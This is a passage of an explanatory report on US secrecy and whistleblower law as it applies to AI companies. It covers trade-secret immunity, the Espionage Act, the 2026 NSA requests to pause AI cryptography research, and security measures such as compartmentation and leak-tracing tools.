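The Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects some disclosures. Nobody can be held liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. People can also include trade secrets in a court filing if they file it under seal, so that the public can't read it. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees.

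Companies must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts, or refer in those contracts to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. A company that does neither can still sue the employee, but cannot collect the extra damages or legal fees.

The immunity has several gaps that matter for AI:

- It does not cover reporters, outside evaluators such as METR, or foreign regulators such as the EU's AI Office.
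- The person must suspect a violation of law. Much of what worries AI researchers, such as releasing a model after a week of testing, may be legal.
- It applies only to trade-secret law. It does not stop a company from dismissing someone, and it does not excuse breaking into files that the person had no right to open.

People who rely on the immunity may also have to defend themselves in court before it protects them. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken boxes of documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. Loftus said the immunity protected him, but the judge refused to dismiss the suit at that stage because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. An engineer in the same position would do better to copy only the few pages that show the violation than to take a whole folder.

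### What classification adds

The United States has no general law against revealing government secrets. Congress has instead passed a number of narrower statutes (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023, *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*). Two of them matter most for AI research.

Section 793 of the Espionage Act, the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, protects information "relating to the national defense" and does not contain the word "classified". Courts read that phrase broadly, but they have generally required that the government was keeping the information secret, and a classification marking is the usual evidence of secrecy. In a typical leak case, prosecutors must prove that the defendant wilfully passed such material to someone not entitled to receive it. If the defendant passed on information rather than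 a document, they must also prove that the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help any foreign nation. They do not have to prove that the leak did any harm or that the defendant wanted it to do harm. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

Section 793 also applies to people who do not leak deliberately. Someone entrusted with national-defence information commits a crime if they lose it through gross negligence, or if they know it has illegally gone missing and do not promptly tell a superior. If the files Anthropic accidentally exposed had included such information, investigators could have asked whether the mistake was a crime. A researcher who noticed a colleague taking classified test results home would therefore have a strong reason to report it.

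Section 798 is narrower and simpler to prosecute. Congress added it in the early 1950s to protect codes and the interception of communications. According to the U.S. Code, it covers classified information about:

- any code, cipher or cryptographic system of the United States or a foreign government;
- devices that governments use, or plan to use, for cryptography or for intercepting communications;
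- the communications-intelligence activities of any government;
- anything learned by intercepting a foreign government's communications.

Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly and wilfully gave the information to an unauthorised person or published it. They do not have to prove that the defendant had reason to expect harm, because Congress in effect assumed that disclosures on this subject cause harm. The maximum is again ten years per count. The section exempts information that a congressional committee lawfully demands, but this helps an insider only after a committee has asked.

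This makes cryptography an unusually risky subject for AI researchers to leak about. A weakness in an encryption standard that the US government uses would easily fit the first category. But section 798 applies only if an agency has specifically restricted the information for national security reasons before it is disclosed, and a phone call asking a company to pause its work doesn't meet that condition.

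Penalties are far heavier for passing defence information directly to a foreign government while intending, or having reason to believe, that it will harm the United States or help the foreign country. Section 794 allows life imprisonment, or the death penalty if the information directly concerns certain subjects, including cryptography.

### Why good motives are not a defence

A person on trial for a leak may not be allowed to tell the jury why the public needed to know. When Daniel Ellsberg's lawyer asked him in 1973 why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the judge would not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct, but judges in later cases have treated motive in much the same way.

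Judges can keep a defendant's motive from the jury, mainly because of how the law is worded. Congress defined these offences by what people disclose and what they know, and wrote no exception for disclosures that serve the public, so motive is irrelevant to guilt. Judges can still consider it at sentencing.

Constitutional arguments have not worked either. In the 1980s Samuel Morison, a US Navy intelligence analyst, gave a British magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. He argued that Congress had meant the Espionage Act for spies, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered a disclosure to the press. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 1988. Judges have been reluctant to second-guess the executive about which secrets are dangerous to reveal, and have worried that secrecy would mean little if each employee could decide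 when to break it. Employees with access to secrets have also usually promised to keep them.

The best reply is that the executive decides what to classify and may be hiding its own mistakes. In 2014 the legal scholar Yochai Benkler proposed a defence for people who reasonably believe they are exposing serious government abuses and take care to limit the harm. Canada already has a public-interest defence for some officials bound to secrecy, though it normally expects them to try official channels first. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects a person prosecuted for leaking to the press. The American rule could therefore change, but a defendant would be unwise to count on it.

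### Permission to publish, for life

Classified work can also restrict what people write decades after they leave. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon without first showing it to the agency, although his employment agreement required him to. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, and ordered him to hand over everything he had earned from the book.

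Snepp's mistake was to skip *pre-publication review*, in which an agency reads a manuscript before anyone else and removes what it considers classified. The author can challenge the cuts in court but must not publish the removed passages in the meantime. The duty never expires and can cover articles, speeches and even fiction that touch on the author's secret work. In 2020 a court ordered Edward Snowden to give up more than $5 million from a memoir and paid speeches that he had not submitted.

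The standard government secrecy agreement does not require people with a clearance to submit their writing for review, but the agreement for especially sensitive intelligence does. Much of the NSA's work on codes falls under the second agreement. A cryptographer at an AI company who joined such a project might therefore need the government's approval, years later, to publish a blog post about why he or she had resigned. If Coxon had been under this kind of obligation, he might have had to submit his posts and wait for approval.

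### Sentences in past leak cases

The best-known recent prosecutions all relied on section 793.

| | What the person disclosed | Outcome | Sentence | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chelsea Manning**, US Army analyst | About 700,000 military and diplomatic documents, to WikiLeaks | A military judge convicted her in 2013 of Espionage Act violations, theft and other offences, but acquitted her of aiding the enemy | 35 years | About 7 years, from May 2010 to May 2017 |
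| **Reality Winner**, NSA contractor | One report on Russian hacking before the 2016 election, to the news site The Intercept | Pleaded guilty in 2018 to one count | 5 years and 3 months | About 4 years before release from prison in June 2021 |
| **Jack Teixeira**, Air National Guard member | Classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, to online chat groups | Pleaded guilty in 2024 to six counts | 15 years | In custody since April 2023 |

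Manning got out of prison early because President Barack Obama shortened her sentence. Teixeira was charged with the same basic offence as Manning and Winner, although he was mostly showing off to friends and they said they wanted the public to know what the government knew.

Winner's case is the most useful comparison for someone at an AI company, because she released a single document on a subject of obvious public interest. Her sentence was more than five times as long as Ding's, although he had copied far more and hoped to profit from it. The three cases can't show how likely a leaker is to go to prison, because they leave out everyone the government never caught or chose not to charge.

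### One disclosure under four degrees of secrecy

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells a reporter that a new model failed a safety test. The test checked whether the model would refuse to help strangers break encryption. The engineer hands over no documents, takes no money and is not planning to join a rival.

Under ordinary company confidentiality, the company would probably dismiss the engineer, who would also lose any unvested shares. The company could also sue, claiming that the test result is a trade secret because competitors could learn from it. It might hesitate, since a lawsuit would draw attention to the failure and could force it to produce the full test records. A criminal charge is unlikely because the engineer did not intend anyone to profit. If the company had broken the law by ignoring the test, the engineer could have told an official in confidence without liability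 under trade-secret law.

A government request to keep the work quiet would change the company's behaviour more than it would change the legal position. Managers who feared losing a government partner would search harder for the source and might be more willing to sue. Prosecutors could try to bring charges under section 793, but they would have to persuade a court that a private company's unclassified test result was national-defence information that the government was keeping secret, and a request alone would be weak evidence of that.

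If only people with security clearances could work on the model, the engineer could lose the clearance as well as the job. The official guidelines for clearances treat mishandling a company's proprietary information as a warning sign, so the engineer could lose the clearance even if the test result was unclassified. Without it, the engineer couldn't do secret work for other employers. FBI agents might also question the engineer, and lying to them is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the original disclosure was legal.

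If the information were formally classified, the engineer could go to prison. Because the engineer only talked to the reporter, prosecutors using section 793 would have to prove that the engineer had reason to believe the information could harm the country or help another one. The engineer could answer that a general statement about a failed test doesn't help anyone break anything. If the engineer had also named a cipher that the government uses and described its weakness, prosecutors could use section 798, which doesn't require that proof. The trade-secret immunity would not protect the engineer from either charge. Winner's case suggests that a conviction could bring several years in prison, and the jury might never hear why the engineer thought people should know.

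## How the US government has begun to treat AI research as secret

By early December 2026 the US government had asked AI companies to keep some of their research quiet, and the companies had mostly complied. There is no public evidence that the government has formally classified anything a company discovered on its own. Most of the secrecy comes from requests, company policies and unpublished rules.

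### The cryptography episode

Encryption protects data because reading it without the key means solving a mathematical problem that would take too long to be practical. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began warning the NSA about their models' progress on such problems. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

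The administration asked the companies to pause. Two anonymous sources told Reuters, in a story that Geo News carried, that Google's work had mostly stopped in November. One of them also said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. They gave no date for OpenAI.

The secret lasted for months and then came out in about a week. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI had held back from possible breakthroughs in cryptography. *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as keeping the company's AI away from the mathematics of breaking encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It uses different mathematics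 and should withstand quantum computers. The government said that discoveries by American AI companies had prompted the warning, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

The New York Times reported the NSA's request the next day. The agency had approached the two companies weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). It wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA.

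On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted officials on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause or identify the weak algorithms. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that, two days later, the New York Times named elliptic-curve cryptography, a very widely used family of methods, as one area of concern.

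Reuters reported the NSA's longer-term plans on 6 December. Besides security clearances for sensitive work, the agency was considering a right to see any significant code-breaking result first, and limits on what commercial users could ask AI to do. It had shown the companies its proposals. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. On a podcast released the same day, Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

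### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts differ on how much choice the companies had. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reports that the NSA "directed" three companies to limit their research, and that its authority to do so is unclear. The other reports describe a request, which, unlike an order, needs no legal authority.

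It is also unclear which companies paused and how completely. Reuters's sources said all three had, but VandeHei could not confirm this. In late November, weeks after it had supposedly paused, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards. The company may have finished that research before October, or the pause may have covered only some kinds of cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI say the papers are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

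The NSA said on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies targeting their technology and staff, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The denial is weaker than it sounds, because the quoted parts of the statement do not directly address the request or the clearance proposal. An agency could ask for a pause in one field and still believe that it was helping the industry as a whole go faster.

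On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a joint statement from the White House, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They could both be accurate if the weaknesses are serious but still take a lot of resources to exploit. Outsiders cannot check this because the details are secret.

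As of 8 December, the measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in AI cryptography research at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Anonymous sources report it; the companies have not confirmed it | An NSA request |
| Restricted access to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found | In force | The companies' decision, after consulting officials |
| A ban on using Claude to find new ways to break common encryption | In force | Anthropic's usage policy |
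| Security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work | Under consideration | Unknown |
| A first look for the NSA at significant findings | Under consideration | Unknown |
| Classification of a company's own results | No public evidence of it | Would depend on the routes described below |

Anthropic's ban shows how far a company can restrict research without any new law. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports that it applies to all customers, including those Anthropic has vetted for security work. The company expects its new safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but concedes that they may block some legitimate work in number theory and the design of new cryptography. That percentage is not very reassuring to academics, because there are so few cryptographers that it could include a large share of the world's cryptography research.

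Grubbs fears that the best researchers will end up inside AI companies, doing work that is effectively classified. Other critics doubt that secrecy will work. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the anonymous sources complained that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones.

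History also supports the critics' doubts about the NSA's role. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which the government would hold spare keys. Castro (2026) points out in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that an independent computer scientist, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in it. Castro also recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, and that the standards agency withdrew the standard after Edward Snowden's disclosures. The NSA both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so if it saw every new weakness first, it would sometimes have a reason to leave one unrepaired.

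A short delay in publishing is easier to justify than a permanent monopoly. Companies and governments need time to replace weak encryption, and publishing an attack before they finish would help criminals. A delay only works if the people replacing the encryption know enough to start, which is presumably why the NSA issued its public warning while the companies withheld their methods.

### Secret tests and an export order

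Cryptography is the clearest case of government secrecy about AI, but there was an earlier case in 2026. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The administration has not published the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers, who is allowed to read it and whether it stops companies sharing models with other governments. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies by September. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

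These unpublished rules can affect which products are available to the public. VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". If the government rejects a model, the company may know why, but customers, rivals and Congress may not even know it was rejected.

The government can also compel companies rather than ask them. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. Any company that the NSA approached later that summer knew about this. Export controls limit who may receive a technology, rather than making it secret. But under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so such an order can also stop colleagues in the same office from sharing their work.

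The companies' links with intelligence agencies are a weaker sign. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board in 2024, and Anthropic put David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, on an advisory council in 2025. Companies targeted by foreign spies would want such people anyway, but their experience would also make it easier for a company to set up a classified project.

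### When the government can classify information

Presidents, not Congress, set most of the rules for classification. Under Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, an authorised official can classify information only if it fits a listed category and the official can describe how its release would damage national security. The information must also be "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the government.

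AI research on code-breaking would easily fit the classification categories, which include cryptology and scientific matters related to national security. The difficulty is ownership, because a company that finds a weakness using its own staff, model and computers has produced that research for itself, not for the government.

The NSA could get around this by paying for the research under a contract that requires secrecy, or by giving the company classified information to build on. It can already classify its own analysis of a weakness that a company reports, but that does not automatically classify the company's original notes. The small team that the New York Times described could therefore be an important step if its members work under a government contract. A right to a first look would probably not be enough, because the order defines control as the authority to regulate access to information,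 and reading a document does not give the agency that authority.

A president could rewrite the order and drop the ownership condition without asking Congress. But the order mainly governs officials, contractors and others who have agreed to protect classified information. Prosecutors would still need a statute, such as the Espionage Act, to punish a researcher who never made such an agreement. Courts have barely tested how that act applies to research the government neither paid for nor supplied.

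### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private work. Defence agencies can inspect applications for US patents, and if one of them decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. An inventor who wilfully disobeys can lose the rights to the invention and spend up to two years in prison. Inventors who comply can ask for compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

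Cryptographers have received some of these secrecy orders. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received one for a cipher device. The government withdrew the order after the university protested. In 1987 three researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, received one for a method of proving identity without revealing a secret. They were not American, had done the work in Israel and had already lectured on it abroad. The Patent Office soon rescinded that order too.

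An AI company can avoid the act by not applying for a patent. It would rarely want a patent for a weakness in someone else's encryption, and American patents do not cover pure mathematics. The act is more likely to affect companies that invent chips or new security products.

### Information that is born secret

Nuclear information is different because it can be secret before any official has seen it. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, creates a category called *Restricted Data*. It includes all data on:

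- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category, and it has now removed most of what people need to run a civilian power station. Anything else is *born secret*, meaning it is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The definition does not mention ownership, and the Energy Department has long held that it covers work by private individuals without government funding.

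The department has used this power on a private company's technology at least once. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed a laser process for enriching uranium, and in 2001 the department classified parts of it. Silex was already cooperating with an American partner and both governments, so no court had to decide whether the department could impose secrecy on an unwilling inventor.

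Some AI outputs could already fall under the rule. If a model trained only on public documents correctly worked out an undisclosed detail of how a hydrogen bomb's stages interact, or designed a better centrifuge for enriching uranium, its answer would still fit the definition, and so would a test transcript that included the answer. It is much less clear whether the model's weights would count, since they contain no readable design and no court has considered the question.

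Companies cannot easily tell when a model has crossed this line, because they would need the secret information to check the model's answers. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it acknowledged that it had tested the model's nuclear knowledge only with unclassified material, and that access to Restricted Data would have made the results more reliable. Anthropic has let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, test its models. An employee who gave a reporter the results might reveal Restricted Data without knowing it. To be convicted, though, the employee must at least have had reason to believe that someone would use the data to harm the United States or help another country.

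The born-secret rule does not extend to encryption, hacking or biology. To treat research in those fields the same way, Congress would have to pass a new law and then persuade the courts that the law was constitutional.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The best test of whether the government can impose secrecy on private research is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The Progressive, a left-wing monthly magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine sent the Energy Department a draft to check. Officials replied that parts were Restricted Data, and the government sued when the editors refused to remove them.

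In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the disputed parts. He believed the article might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner, though he did not think readers could build one at home. He accepted that wrongly stopping the article would damage free speech, but reasoned that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war in which nobody would have any rights left. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly lets the government ask a court to stop such disclosures.

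The ban lasted about six months. In September a small newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter by the amateur researcher Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled, and the magazine ran Morland's article in its November issue.

Warren's order shows that a judge may stop people from publishing even if they never worked for the government or promised to keep its secrets. But it does not bind other judges, and Warren's case involved a specific statute and information about the hydrogen bomb. For a weakness in encryption, the government would have no equivalent statute and would need to show that publication would cause grave and immediate harm. It might be able to show this for a working attack that is cheap to run against a cipher banks use every day, but it would struggle to do so for a theorem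 that might lead to an attack in ten years.

### The encryption cases of the 1990s

In the 1990s the government's export rules classed strong encryption software as a munition, required a licence to send it abroad and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and sued in 1995 after officials told him he needed a licence. A federal judge ruled that computer source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, by two votes to one.

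The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before they had reheard it. Also in 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the challenge to the export rules back to a lower court. Earlier, in 1996, a judge in Washington sided with the government against Philip Karn, an engineer who could freely export a book of encryption code but needed a licence to export the same code on a disk.

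The researchers got most of what they wanted, but never got a final ruling that the government lacked the power to restrict them. Bernstein and Karn wanted to distribute tools that protect people's data. Publishing a method of breaking common encryption would be more obviously harmful, so government lawyers would have a better argument against an AI company that did so than they had against Snuffle.

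### The First Amendment objection

American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraints*, which are orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, even though the documents were classified and an insider had leaked them. Mathematicians who discover a weakness themselves have a stronger claim than those newspapers, because they have taken nothing from the government and, unlike Frank Snepp, have never signed an agreement to let it review their writing. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1978 that export rules were unconstitutional where they required people to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas from private research.

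Defenders of secrecy can reply that the Constitution does not require the government to wait for a disaster. Judges have allowed restrictions on speech when the danger was grave enough, as Warren did, and they usually defer to officials on national security. The government can also regulate what people do with a model without censoring what they write. A limit on running thousands of chips to attack a cipher looks more like a control on dangerous equipment than a ban on a mathematics paper, although judges might recognize that the limit's real purpose was to prevent the paper, if it was.

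The government's better option is to avoid a First Amendment dispute by getting companies and engineers to consent to secrecy. The First Amendment restrains the government, so an engineer cannot normally use it against a private employer that keeps research confidential. If the company accepts a classified contract and the engineer accepts a clearance, the engineer also makes a personal promise that courts will usually enforce, as they did against Snepp.

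The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing other people's speech on the government's behalf. A researcher whose employer blocked a paper at the NSA's request could argue that the June export order turned the request into a threat. The researcher would need evidence that officials had linked the order to the request, and most of that evidence would be in private conversations between the companies and the government.

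## The case that leaks will decline

If AI companies take on classified work and their researchers accept security clearances, many insiders will face restrictions that no company could impose alone. One forecast is that they will then tell outsiders much less. People who have made parts of this argument mostly wanted to stop Chinese spies rather than whistleblowers, but security measures such as locked rooms and searches of staff messages can stop both.

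Leopold Aschenbrenner made a well-known version of this case in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He published the series in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him for alleged leaking. He wrote that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that they chatted about their work at parties. He thought protecting the most advanced models from a determined China would require something close to a government project, because only the government could vet people intensively and threaten them with prison. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, used interviews with more than 100 specialists to work out how to set up and secure such a project.

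The research organisation RAND has published the most detailed list of measures. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of security, from basic precautions to near-total isolation, but does not recommend a particular level for any company.

### Heavier penalties

If their work were classified, engineers who talked to a reporter would risk prison as well as their jobs. Well-paid people with long careers ahead of them have a lot to lose, so this would probably deter some of them.

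But criminologists have generally found that longer sentences deter people less than a higher chance of getting caught. Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and found much stronger evidence for the effect of certainty of punishment than for that of severity. In an experiment that he and Greg Pogarsky published in 2003, students could cheat on a trivia quiz to win a cash bonus. Fewer cheated when detection was more likely, but a harsher punishment made no clear difference.

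A researcher who thinks a model could kill people is not much like a student cheating on a quiz, and may accept punishment for acting from conscience. Daniel Ellsberg did so when he copied the Pentagon Papers, expecting to spend the rest of his life in prison. Most AI insiders have been more cautious. Those who supplied evidence from inside a company have usually hidden their names, which suggests that the risk of getting caught matters a good deal to them.

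Classification would increase a leaker's risk of being caught as well as the prison sentence. A company can search its own systems, but FBI agents can get a warrant to search a suspect's personal phone and email. In April 2025 the Justice Department also dropped a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations.

### Choosing staff by clearance

A clearance requirement screens people before they have any secrets to leak. Investigators check an applicant's criminal record and finances, may interview friends and relatives, and sometimes use a polygraph, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Some applicants fail, and others never apply, which may matter more. A researcher who dislikes military work, or wants to be free to criticise an employer, would probably avoid a job that came with a lifelong duty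 of secrecy. The people who took the job would be more comfortable with secrecy and could lose their clearance if they leaked.

Companies can do some of this without the government. OpenAI had introduced stricter staff vetting by July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

Vetting has a mixed record against people who leak to the public. Manning, Snowden, Winner and Teixeira all held clearances. Investigators mainly look for people who are unreliable or whom a foreign government could bribe or blackmail, so a strong conscience would not normally disqualify an applicant.

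The companies would also lose talent if staff needed clearances. According to AI Frontiers, the checks can take months or years, and by one measure nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, replied that the strictest rules would affect only small groups working directly on the most advanced models.

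Nevo's reply makes the plan more practical but weakens the forecast. If only small groups need clearances, thousands of other employees can still tell reporters about contracts, staffing and content rules, which make up much of what has leaked so far.

### Compartmentation

*Compartmentation* means dividing secret work so that each person sees only the part needed for the job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting research ideas, and their levels show how strict it can get:

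- **Level 2:** managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it.
- **Level 3:** each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement.
- **Level 4:** each compartment has separate encryption keys, so a person who breaks into one cannot read the others.
- **Level 5:** people in the most sensitive compartments work in no other.

Fewer people then know each secret, so investigators have fewer suspects if it leaks. When The Intercept asked the government in 2017 about a report Reality Winner had leaked to it, the NSA found that six people had printed the document. Of those six, only Winner had emailed The Intercept from a work computer, and FBI agents were at her house within days. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at an AI company need the key details of any one breakthrough.

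OpenAI has tried a mild form of this, which it calls "information tenting". According to Futurism, it has limited how many employees can access sensitive information and where they may discuss it. The Financial Times reported that people building the o1 model in 2024, under the code name Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was inside the "Strawberry tent" before talking about it in shared areas. Reuters still described the project by name that July, two months before OpenAI released the model, drawing partly on an internal document.

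Stricter compartments might have kept Strawberry secret, but they would also have slowed the work, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts whom RAND consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures were useful and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States would do better to advance at 90% of its current speed and keep its lead than to have China steal everything. He accepts that no company wants to slow down alone, which is one reason he wants the government involved.

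His answer covers speed but not safety. During the Manhattan Project, the US wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, the army did not tell workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant what the material was for. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited and realised they were storing it in ways that could start a nuclear chain reaction. Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bomb, had to send Richard Feynman to explain the danger. An AI team could make a similar mistake if it saw a model behave oddly without knowing that another team had traced the same behaviour to a serious fault.

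A company could reduce this danger by giving a safety team access to every compartment. But that team would then know the most about the company's problems, and its members are probably the employees most likely to think the public should hear about them.

### Controlled rooms and devices

Linwei Ding took Google's files by pasting their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. He could not easily have done this in a *SCIF*, a sealed room that meets government standards for secret work. The computers there are not connected to outside networks, and people leave their phones outside.

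AI companies have begun to copy parts of this arrangement. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that OpenAI has installed fingerprint scanners and keeps some of its technology on offline computers. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that is closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). RAND's fourth security level adds searches of people leaving secure areas, and its fifth might require some staff to live on site. The SL5 Task Force, an industry group of around 40 people, aims to give US companies the option of the highest level of security within three years, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

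These controls are much better at stopping people from copying files than from talking. A researcher can remember that a test failed and tell a friend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that people can convey even valuable technical ideas in a brief conversation.

Making documents harder to copy could still help companies a great deal. If insiders could no longer take documents out, there might be just as many stories, but companies could deny them much more easily. Meta's chatbot rules caused the company so much trouble partly because Reuters had the text.

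Recent evidence does not support the forecast very well. On 24 November 2026, Constantin described the new security measures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the same day Axios published insiders' fears about unreleased models at two of those companies. Supporters can fairly answer that the companies designed most of these measures to protect technology rather than staff opinions, and that none of the sources was known to face prison for talking.

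### Monitoring staff

After Snowden's disclosures the NSA began to treat every employee as a possible risk. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, told AI Frontiers that the agency monitored staff extensively for unusual activity. It also required two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. RAND's fourth level goes further by having a security team compare building-entry logs, travel, meetings and the content of staff messages, and investigate anyone whose pattern changes. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to Constantin.

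OpenAI has reportedly used its own technology to look for leakers. In February 2026 The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the company's security team had a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* explains how it works:

1. A news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears.
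2. Security staff feed the text into the tool.
3. The tool searches for files and message channels that contain the published information.
4. It suggests possible sources of the leak by showing who had access to them.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what makes this version special. The Decoder suggests it may use an internal data-analysis agent that OpenAI's engineers had recently described. That agent can also draw on Slack and company documents. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

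Most of the people the search identifies as possible leakers will be innocent, and it may miss the real source, who could have heard the news at lunch. But OpenAI's staff write a great deal down. Former employees cited by Palazzolo in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* said everyone constantly used Slack to discuss work when the company had about 3,000 employees.

Several leaks by the same person would be much easier to trace than one. Suppose 300 of 3,000 employees had access to the facts in each of three stories. If access to each story were unrelated to access to the others, only about three people would appear on all three lists by chance. In practice, senior staff would appear on many lists, so the company would have more than three suspects, but still few enough to question one by one.

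This kind of search fits the research on deterrence because it makes detection more likely without changing the penalty. An investigator might once have needed weeks to check who had seen a document, and would have done so only for serious leaks. A company with a good search tool can check every story. Such a tool deters people only if they know about it, so whoever told The Information about OpenAI's tool may have helped the company deter leaks.

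Companies can also set a *canary trap* by giving each person a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies whoever received it. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by varying the number of spaces between sentences in emails that looked identical. A careful reporter can defeat most of these traps by paraphrasing the document instead of publishing it.

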